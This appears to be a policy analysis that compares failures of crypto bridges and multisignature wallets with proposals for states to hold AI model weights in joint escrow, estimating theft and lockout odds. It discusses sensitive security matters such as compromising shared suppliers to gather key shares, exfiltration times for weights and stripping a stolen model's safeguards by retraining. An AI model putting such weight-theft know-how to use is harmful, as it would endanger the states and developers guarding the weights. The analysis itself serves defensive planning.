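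The other main complaint was self-interest. Parity and Polkadot had a great deal to gain, and one opponent argued that anyone in that position would have a reason to bribe people or manipulate public opinion. The same person conceded that Parity might be acting in good faith, but thought a rule had to be safe even when petitioners were not. This is a strong argument because Ethereum had no court or written standard for checking a decision. Another participant was surprised that the editors had approved the text within 40 minutes. The speed did not help the draft's reputation, although approval meant only that it was clear enough to publish.

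Some objections were weaker. One opponent said the contract had no underlying flaw and somebody had misused it, which is hard to accept because the library let any stranger become its owner. Others said a rescue would reward Parity for failing to have its changes audited. It would have, but most of the frozen money belonged to customers, who had not written the code.

A general procedure would have answered the complaint about favouritism. An earlier proposal, EIP-867, set out a standard form in which anyone could request the recovery of lost funds. Schoedon supported it too, but did not want to wait for it. Critics of EIP-867 feared that developers would spend their meetings judging hundreds of claims. Schoedon summarised the objections to the two proposals as "we don't want a process for that" and "we don't want elitist proposals", and he had a point. One participant divided the community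 into four groups according to which proposals they would accept. Suppose 40% would accept neither, 25% only the general procedure, 20% only the single exception, and 15% either. The general procedure would get 40% support and the exception 35%, so neither would win a majority, although 60% of people would accept some kind of rescue.

Nobody knows what proportion of people supported a rescue, but in a week-long poll in April 2018, again weighted by ether, about 55% of the vote was against EIP-999, 39% was in favour and the rest was neutral. Only about 4% of all ether was used to vote. The result was not binding, and Schoedon had said during the vote that he did not endorse it. A poll weighted by wealth is also a poor measure of fairness, and people with a stake in the outcome have more reason to vote. That should have favoured the owners of the frozen funds, if it favoured anyone, so their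 defeat does suggest that a rescue lacked broad support.

Ethereum's developers never included the proposal in an upgrade. The wallets were still frozen in December 2026, despite the later appeal on the owners' behalf, *EIP-XXXX*.

Ethereum helped the DAO's investors but not Parity's customers, partly because far more people had a personal interest in the first rescue. The DAO theft involved more than 4% of all ether, and Parity's freeze about half a percent. In 2016 the network also had to act by a certain date to stop a thief from profiting, whereas the Parity wallets were frozen with no deadline, and delay hurt only their owners. The DAO fork also made a second fork harder to justify, because it had split the community and left many people determined that it should remain an exception.

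### Ronin's users got their money back, Harmony's did not

Reversing the Ronin and Harmony thefts with a fork was never a serious prospect, because the thieves could spend the ether immediately. Once stolen coins have passed through exchanges and mixers, recovering them means taking them from whoever holds them now. Someone therefore had to fund any compensation.

In April 2022 Sky Mavis raised $150 million in a funding round led by the exchange Binance, and said it would combine this with its own money to reimburse Ronin's users. The bridge reopened in June with every user's deposit backed again, except for the 56,000 ether belonging to the Axie DAO's treasury, which Sky Mavis left uncovered while investigators tried to recover it. Sky Mavis owed its customers ether, so reimbursing them became cheaper as the price of ether fell. By late June the price was well under half of what it had been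 on the day of the theft.

Investigators recovered only about 7% of the stolen money, measured in dollars. Chainalysis announced in September 2022 that more than $30 million had been seized, and Norwegian police seized almost $6 million more in early 2023. If Ronin's users had depended on recovery, most of them would have lost nearly all the money they had in the bridge.

Harmony had no such investors. In July 2022 it proposed creating up to 4.97 billion new units of its currency, ONE, over three years and giving them to the victims. At about two cents each, these would have covered the full $100 million, and a second option would have covered half. But new units make existing ones less valuable, so everyone who held ONE would have paid for the theft, including people who had never used the bridge. Harmony dropped the idea after an outcry and said it would draw on its treasury instead. No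 repayment on the scale of Ronin's followed, and the tokens representing deposits on the bridge kept trading far below their old value.

Recovery hardly helped Harmony's users either. In January 2023 the exchanges Binance and Huobi froze accounts the thieves were using to move some of the money, and recovered 124 bitcoin. This was worth about $2.6 million at the time, less than 3% of the loss.

The two bridges had failed in much the same way, and their users had done nothing different. The difference was that Sky Mavis ran a business that investors thought was worth rescuing. A depositor can't tell from a contract whether investors would rescue the operator, and an operator's promise to compensate is worth less when the operator is doing badly, as it may be after a large theft.

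### Court orders after the Binance theft

The $6.3 billion theft from Binance on 29 October 2026, which affected wallets on ten blockchains, led to the largest legal effort so far to recover stolen cryptocurrency. Binance says it has absorbed the financial impact itself (Nagraj, 2026, *Binance Abu Dhabi mega-injunction ‘one of largest freezing orders ever made’*), so the company rather than its customers is now pursuing the money.

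On 18 November the courts of the Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial centre with its own legal system, granted Binance two orders. One was a worldwide freezing injunction, which bars people connected with the theft from disposing of assets and requires them to provide information. *Binance secures order to freeze stolen $6.5bn crypto* (Malinga, 2026) reports that the injunction covers up to $6.5 billion in assets, including funds in identified wallets. The other order asserts that the stolen coins belong to Binance and requires whoever has them to hand them over.

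Nobody knew who controlled most of those wallets, so Binance's lawyers, Gibson Dunn, served the orders through the ledger by sending a nearly worthless amount of bitcoin to each of about 23,500 addresses. Lyon (2026), in *Binance uses crypto dust to freeze $6.5B in stolen bitcoin*, explains that this cannot physically freeze anything. Bitcoin has no operator who could carry out a court's instructions, and whoever has the key can still spend the coins. Under the orders, anyone who disobeys may be held in contempt of court, but that is unlikely to deter hackers who work for the North Korean state.

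The threat does matter to everyone the hackers have to deal with. Gibson Dunn keeps a list of some 26,000 addresses connected with the theft and updates it as the coins move, so that businesses can recognise and freeze the coins. An exchange that accepts coins from a listed address after receiving the order risks punishment itself. But the list can also include the addresses of people who unknowingly received stolen coins, and Lyon cites a report that the injunction reaches third parties who had no part in the hack.

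Courts can do more where a company controls the token. CoinLab's *Abu Dhabi court* (2026) reports that the court ordered 18 firms, including Circle, to keep stolen tokens frozen. Circle can carry out such an order for USDC immediately, without the holder's key.

A US court has authorised the seizure or restraint of more than $1.2 billion, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Court Authorizes Seizure or Restraint of More Than $1.2 Billion* (2026). The Justice Department describes this as part of more than $2.7 billion that US agencies and private companies had frozen by mid-November. That would be about 43% of the stolen money within little more than two weeks, whereas investigators recovered about 7% from the Ronin theft over almost a year. But Binance still has to prove its claim to the frozen money before anyone returns it.

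### Which rescues needed an outside authority

Keyholders and operators can limit a loss by themselves if they have prepared. Ronin's operators paused the bridge in 2024 without needing anyone's permission, and a rate limit takes effect automatically. Their keys are of little use for reversing a loss once the money has gone or the code has been deleted.

| Case | What the owners got | Who made it possible |
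|---|---|---|
| The DAO, 2016 | Refunds in ether | Most of Ethereum's participants |
| Parity, November 2017 | Nothing | Ethereum's participants declined to act |
| Ronin, 2022 | Deposits replaced, except the Axie DAO's | Sky Mavis and its investors |
| Harmony, 2022 | A small part of the loss | Exchanges that froze accounts |
| Binance, 2026 | Binance covered the loss; over $2.7 billion frozen | Binance, token issuers, exchanges and courts |

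Sky Mavis could replace lost money with investors' help because doing so took wealth but no special authority. Replacement works only for assets that somebody can buy more of. Recovering the original asset from an unwilling holder or a broken contract always depended on someone who was not a keyholder but could overrule the ledger, or who controlled a token or account that the thief relied on. White hats are an exception because they return money by choice.

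Owners might therefore want such an authority to exist. But anyone who can take an asset back from a thief can also take it from its owner, and a government or court can pressure them to do so. Circle can freeze stolen USDC, but it can also freeze the USDC of any honest holder. A count of who can move or block an asset should include that authority along with the keyholders, even though it holds no keys.

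## What these failures imply for AI weights held jointly by states

No group of states is known to hold an AI model's weights in escrow, and nobody seems to have published a working prototype, so anyone judging the idea has to reason from other assets that several keyholders guard together. Bridges and multisignature wallets are useful comparisons because so many have failed in public, but weights differ from coins in ways that sometimes help a state and sometimes hurt it.

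### Proposals without a prototype

The idea of sharing control of a model predates the current dispute over access. In *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) proposed dividing a model's parameters among several parties so that none could run it alone. They tested how much training a party with only some of the parameters would need to restore the original performance. The amount depended less on how many parameters were missing than on their type and position in the model. A government with most of a model might therefore find the rest easy or hard to rebuild, depending on which parameters it lacked.

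*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) adds two ways to make a model run only when every party agrees. The parties could compute on encrypted data or put the model in sealed hardware, which the paper describes as still hypothetical.

More recent proposals rely on keys. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", in which AI chips encrypt the weights during training and a central or multilateral body issues the decryption keys. This is meant to prevent unapproved releases, not to guarantee anyone access. Forethought's note would require six of nine founding states to agree to decrypt. That is closer to escrow, but the note's author does not plan to develop it further.

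The technical components are also unfinished. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews a related idea, in which several governments would have to approve a training run with their keys, and states that "No prototype exists". It lists key management and unresponsive signatories among the open questions. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society what AI security needs most. A tamper-proof module for storing weights came eighth and was listed as something still to be designed and built.

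*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes the nearest real trial, in which the UK's AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy software developer, ran the small model GPT-2 in a secure enclave. A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer meant to keep its contents hidden even from the machine's operator. The institute could question the model without seeing its weights, and Anthropic could not see the questions. Both the model and the questions were already public, so nobody had a reason to attack the enclave.

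### The argument

The case against relying on a stated threshold has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Weight escrow guarantees a state access through an m-of-n rule.
2. In cryptocurrency, such rules have failed because several keys secretly depended on one party, or because too few keys remained usable.
3. States depend on allies, hardware suppliers, cloud companies and the model's developer, so their key shares can fail together in the same ways.
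4. Therefore a state cannot judge from the threshold alone how hard the weights are to steal, or how likely it is to get them when it needs them.

This conclusion doesn't imply that escrow is useless, or that a state with a poor escrow is worse off than a state with none. But a government that trusts its escrow may spend less on other protection, which leaves it more exposed if that trust is misplaced.

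### A key is not enough to run a model

The first premise overstates what escrow provides, because access takes more than a key. A state also needs chips, electricity, software and people who can operate the model. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the cost of nationally controlled infrastructure for running models at tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A government that has not spent this money could win the vote and receive the file but have nowhere to run it.

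The deposited weights also go out of date. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, after two years somebody could train an equally good model with an eighth of the computing power. The escrow keeps its value only if the developer deposits each new version, and the developer or its government can end the guarantee by no longer depositing them.

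An encrypted file looks like random data, so the keyholders cannot tell whether it contains the promised model, last year's version or nothing of use. An enclave would help states check, because they could question the deposited model inside it and compare its answers with those from the developer's public service.

A more serious weakness is that the key shares protect only the stored file. Chips must use decrypted weights, so a model in daily use is exposed in every data centre that runs it. Forethought would put half of its project's data centres in the United States, the country the encryption is meant to guard against. The weights there would be only as safe as the hardware. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a thief might need to compromise only one of their tamper-resistant devices to extract a powerful model.

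When a bridged token exists on several blockchains and all the copies share one vault, Ahmadvand and colleagues score it by its weakest deployment, because a thief will enter there. A state should judge a model the same way, by the least secure place that has a usable copy, which may be the developer's own servers.

### What carries over from cryptocurrency

The record of bridge thefts cannot show how often shared keys fail, but examples are enough for the argument here, and in many cases the threshold was a poor guide to how many independent parties controlled the keys. Ronin required five signatures, but one company could produce all five. Multichain split its keys among several computers, and one arrest made every share unusable.

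Carelessness doesn't explain all the failures. Professional cryptographers lost the result of their own election because one trustee lost a key, and Liquid's signers kept their keys in specialised devices but still released bitcoin in exchange for counterfeit tokens.

A bridge has to sign transactions at any hour, so its keys sit on working servers, which is how thieves reached Harmony's. An escrow for AI weights, by contrast, might go years without a request, so its holders could keep their shares offline in safes. This should make remote theft much harder, but it also makes it easier to lose shares without noticing, because holders would rarely use them. A state considering weight escrow should therefore worry more about lockouts than the bridge thefts alone would suggest.

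Drills can reduce that risk. The holders can encrypt a harmless message with the public key that protects the weights and then decrypt it together. If this works, enough shares are usable, and nobody has had to decrypt the weights.

### What states have in common

States that want escrow because they depend on foreign AI probably also depend on foreigners for other things. Woodward and Rogoyski cite figures from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that put the American and Chinese share of the computing power behind frontier AI at about 90%. About 70% of the national AI projects the centre tracks have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. The centre concludes that a country that builds its own data centres to avoid American cloud services mostly moves its exposure to another layer of American technology.

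The cutoff in June 2026 showed that such a dependence can go unnoticed until access fails. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) dates the order against foreign access to 12 June and Anthropic's suspension of its two models to the next day. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* explains that Anthropic could not apply the ban selectively on a shared cloud service, so it switched the models off for everyone. Because the order bound Anthropic and not the cloud platforms, businesses lost the models on every platform at once, and even customers who had signed up with several platforms as a precaution had depended on a single supplier.

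Key shares could have a common supplier in the same way. Most states would presumably keep theirs in tamper-resistant devices, and those that cannot build good ones would have to buy them. Such purchases have long raised suspicion. Aarne and Petrie, for example, mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. For their chips, they suggest that rival blocs each build a security processor and that the device lock itself if the two disagree. Escrow could use a simpler version, with devices from different makers in different countries, but the devices would all still have to carry out the same joint calculation.

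Alliances are another source of dependence among the key holders, and this one is public. The nine founding countries in Forethought's proposal are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence as the Five Eyes. If they acted together, they could block decryption by themselves and would need only one more government to decrypt the weights, so the effective threshold is two for anyone who regards them as one party.

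Forethought's proposal also has a second rule, which does not match the first. Releasing a model's weights would require two-thirds of the votes as well as two-thirds of the founders, and the United States would have 52% of the votes. The United States could therefore vote down a release, but six other founders would still have the shares needed to decrypt the weights. Neither side could be sure which rule would be followed in a crisis.

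Other dependencies would be harder to see. A state has good reason to hide how it guards its share, because the details would help a spy, so outsiders may learn even less about its arrangements than depositors could about Ronin's.

### Seven states, five shares

Suppose seven states, A to G, each hold one share of a decryption key, and any five shares can decrypt the weights. States A, B and C keep their shares in devices from one supplier, which can update the devices remotely. D and E have little expertise and let the model's developer operate their shares. F and G manage their own shares.

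| Share | Parties that can use it |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | The state itself; the hardware supplier |
| D, E | The state itself; the developer |
| F, G | The state itself |

A thief who compromises the supplier gets three shares, and one who also compromises the developer gets the other two. The effective threshold is therefore two companies, although the agreement requires five governments. If one government can compel both companies to cooperate in secret, it can get all five shares by itself.

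Any three states can also lock out the other four by losing their shares or refusing to use them. The hardware supplier alone can cause the same lockout, because a faulty update or an export ban that disables its three devices leaves only four working shares.

The effect on the odds is large. In the table, each state and each company is assumed to have an independent 5% chance of being compromised and a separate 5% chance of being unavailable when somebody needs the weights.

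| Arrangement | Chance of theft | Chance of lockout |
|---|---|---|
| Seven states with nothing in common | 1 in 166,000 | 0.4% |
| The same states with the shared supplier and the developer | 1 in 310 | 6.4% |

The two companies make theft more than 500 times as likely, mostly because there is a 1 in 400 chance that a thief compromises both. The risk of lockout rises mainly because the supplier can fail.

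A higher threshold would be a poor remedy. If the weights required six shares, a thief would need the two companies and one more state, but any two governments could block a release. It would be better to limit how many shares any one outside party can reach. With seven shares and a threshold of five, the group can lose two shares and still release the weights, so that limit should be two. If C moved its share to a different supplier's device, no single company could lock the group out, and a thief would have to compromise at least three parties. It would be better still if D and E took back their shares.

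### A theft that leaves the original in place

Somebody was bound to notice the Ronin theft eventually, because the money was gone and a public ledger had recorded the payments. Copying weights leaves the original in place, and no ledger records the copy. The owners might never learn of the theft, or they might learn of it from an intelligence agency or a rival's suddenly improved products.

They could not reverse it either. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control of weights once somebody publishes them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right points. Chips are probably one such point, since a large model needs a lot of computing power. However, chip controls do little against a thief that already has data centres, as a major state would. The thief can also retrain the model to remove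 its safeguards.

Sky Mavis could reimburse Ronin's customers because any ether could replace what was stolen. States whose AI weights are stolen still have the weights, but they lose the assurance that nobody else can use them, and neither money nor another copy can restore that assurance.

Even a lawful release of weights is harder to take back than a payment. Each transfer from a multisignature wallet needs new signatures, so the keyholders can change their minds before the next one. But once five states have helped a sixth decrypt the weights, that state can keep the decrypted copy for good. A separate key for each version of the model would at least prevent one approval from decrypting every version.

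### Rate limits work on a service, not on a file

A rate limit protects most of a bridge's money because a thief can take only a small share of the ether, such as 1%, at a time. It does little to protect AI weights that the holders hand over in full.

Limits on outgoing data can help while the weights are still in a data centre. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of security rules for AI developers, would keep weights in isolated networks and cap how much data may leave each one. Larger transfers would have to go out on encrypted physical media. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a model of that size would take a little over six hours to copy out through an ordinary one-gigabit connection. Under a cap of ten gigabytes a day, it would take 280 days, and somebody might notice in that time. A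 partial file may still be valuable, though, since a thief may be able to retrain what is missing.

Escrow can undo this protection. If encrypted copies of the weights are already in seven countries, a thief who has one needs only the key, which is typically 32 bytes long. No practical limit on outgoing data would slow the theft of a file that small. Keeping the weights in fewer places would protect them better, but would defeat the purpose of escrow for a state that wants a copy beyond Washington's reach.

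A limit does work if the states share access to a hosted model instead of its weights. Each government could have a daily allowance of questions. A thief who took over an account would get some answers but not the weights, and the operator could cut the account off.

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a way to do this without a central host. Each participant runs one part of the model, and the parts keep changing together so that old parts don't work with new ones. As a toy example, suppose one participant multiplies by 2 and the next by 3, which gives 6 times the input. Later they switch to 4 and 1.5, which still gives 6. A thief who combines the old 2 with the new 1.5 gets 3 instead. Real models are far more complicated, but the aim is still to prevent anyone from assembling the model from parts collected at different times. However, the model stops if every participant with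 a particular part withdraws. States would have to rely on each other for every answer instead of for one release.

### Better guards and stronger thieves

Some readers will object that governments are better at security than start-ups. Governments have intelligence services, guarded buildings and experience with nuclear codes, and few would let an attacker reach four keys through one engineer's laptop. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing weights. On this view, a state that joins an escrow brings security that no bridge had.

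Jointly held AI weights would also attract attackers that few bridges faced. North Korea robbed bridges for money, but several governments with larger intelligence services would want a leading model for military reasons. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says developers could need many years to secure weights against the most capable states. It suggests keeping the weights in a few physical locations, which again conflicts with giving every member a copy. The country that hosts the developer may also be a threat. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which discusses escrow for resources such as AI chips, warns that a United States with powerful AI might be able to steal back its deposit.

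A thief can also choose which states to rob and, with a threshold of five out of seven, needs only the five easiest shares, so excellent security in the other two capitals adds nothing. Breaking in is also getting cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in March 2026 the best public model could complete a little over half of a simulated attack on a company, at about £65 per full attempt. They also cite a July 2026 assessment by the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart. In that assessment, the strongest models with unpublished weights, with their safeguards switched off, completed a simulated 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network six or seven times in ten. Such an attack would not reach a share in an offline safe, but it could reach the officials and suppliers who look after it.

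The keyholders are among the most likely thieves. A member state already has one share and needs only four of the other six, while an outsider needs five of the seven. If each share has an independent 5% chance of being stolen, a member succeeds about once in 11,600 tries and an outsider about once in 166,000. The member also meets the other holders regularly and knows their procedures.

States would probably guard their shares better than Sky Mavis guarded its keys, but it is unclear whether they would guard them well enough. Even if they did, an attacker might not have to breach as many states as the stated threshold suggests, because compromising a common supplier could expose several shares at once.

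### Governments that will not sign

Bridge validators normally sign whatever meets the rules, but a government decides each time whether signing serves its interests. A request to release an escrowed model would probably come during a dispute.

Suppose the seven states had held Anthropic's models in escrow in June 2026. An ally that had lost access would have needed four others to join it in defying the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Washington can restore access selectively and attach conditions, as when the United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China. A keyholder that hoped for early readmission would have had a good reason not to sign, and three such refusals would have blocked access without the US government interfering with any of the keys.

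How quickly the governments can agree also matters. Washington lifted the order less than three weeks after issuing it, so if the seven governments had needed a month to agree, the release would have come after the cutoff ended. A month's wait might be acceptable for a longer cutoff.

Aarne and Petrie consider a similar problem in an agreement where states jointly approve the rules that AI chips enforce. Any state with a veto could let the current rules expire, disable everyone's chips and demand concessions. They suggest letting a majority extend the existing rules when the members can't agree on new ones. Escrow could similarly make continued access the default. Each state would run the model on sealed hardware in its own territory, and its permission would renew automatically unless a majority objected. But a majority could still cut off a state it disliked, and everyone would have to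 trust the hardware.

They also note that some people might welcome a veto, because it would let AI development continue only with every major party's consent. A lockout is a disaster for a state that wants insurance against being cut off, but it may be what a group wanted if it set up the escrow to keep a dangerous model unused.

### The price of a spare copy

Parity's customers could not recover their frozen ether from a backup, but weights can be copied. If a key is lost, anyone with another copy can replace the locked file, though deciding who should hold that copy is difficult.

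The developer almost certainly has a copy of the weights, since it has to train and serve the model. This copy doesn't protect a state that fears being cut off, because the US government can block access to it. But a thief could use it as well as any other copy, so it undermines joint control.

A second group of keyholders could guard a spare copy under a different key. Suppose this group is five courts, any three of which can open the copy, and each court has an independent 5% chance of losing its share and a 5% chance of having it stolen. Adding the group reduces the chance that everyone is locked out from 0.4% to about one in 230,000. But it raises the chance of theft from one in 166,000 to about one in 860, because a thief can attack whichever group is weaker.

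Each state could instead have a complete copy. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that an allied AI project could transfer its weights to licensed companies or agencies in each member country, if their security was good enough. No ally could then block another by refusing to sign. But if there were seven copies, each with an independent 5% risk of theft, the chance of at least one theft would be about 30%.

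Woodward and Rogoyski recommend a simpler way for states to gain independence, which is to keep weights they have lawfully obtained and the capacity to run them. Anyone can already download models such as Kimi K3, so a leak would reveal nothing new, and a state can run its copy without another government's agreement. The drawback is that the model is weaker. In the simulated attack from the July assessment, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. A state that can accept that gap may not need escrow. Other states should at least have the open model running as a fallback for when the keyholders disagree.

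### What to ask before relying on the escrow

A state can use past failures to draw up questions for the other keyholders, the developer and itself. Some of the questions below adapt checks that Ahmadvand and colleagues apply to bridges and rerun when the public ledger shows that somebody has changed a bridge's settings. No ledger would record that a government had replaced its key device or hired a new contractor, so the escrow agreement should require members to report such changes.

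| What went wrong | Question to ask | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ronin's leftover permission gave one company a fifth signature | Who can use a share without asking the state that holds it, and when does the permission end? | The developer, until further notice |
| One deceived developer at Harmony probably led to two keys | How few parties would a thief have to compromise to get m shares? | Fewer than m, or nobody has counted |
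| One update leaked three keys at Force Bridge | Which devices, programs and updates do several shares rely on? | One supplier can reach more than n − m shares |
| Humanity Protocol's thief captured the right to upgrade the bridge | Who can replace a keyholder or lower the threshold, and after what delay? | One party, immediately |
| Bybit's signers approved an order they could not read | How does each state check what it is decrypting and who will receive it? | It relies on the requester's screen |
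| Parity's owners had every key but no working program | Could the states decrypt and run the model without the developer or a foreign cloud? | Only with the developer's software |
| Multichain's team could not sign without one man's account | Whose absence would disable several shares at once? | A supplier or official with no substitute |
| A trustee in the cryptologists' election had lost a key | When did every holder last help to decrypt a test message? | When the escrow was set up |
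| Ethereum's participants declined to restore Parity's wallets | Which n − m + 1 states might refuse to sign, and under whose pressure? | Allies of the country that imposed the cutoff |
| Nobody noticed the Ronin theft for six days | How would the members find out that somebody had copied the weights? | When the model turned up elsewhere |
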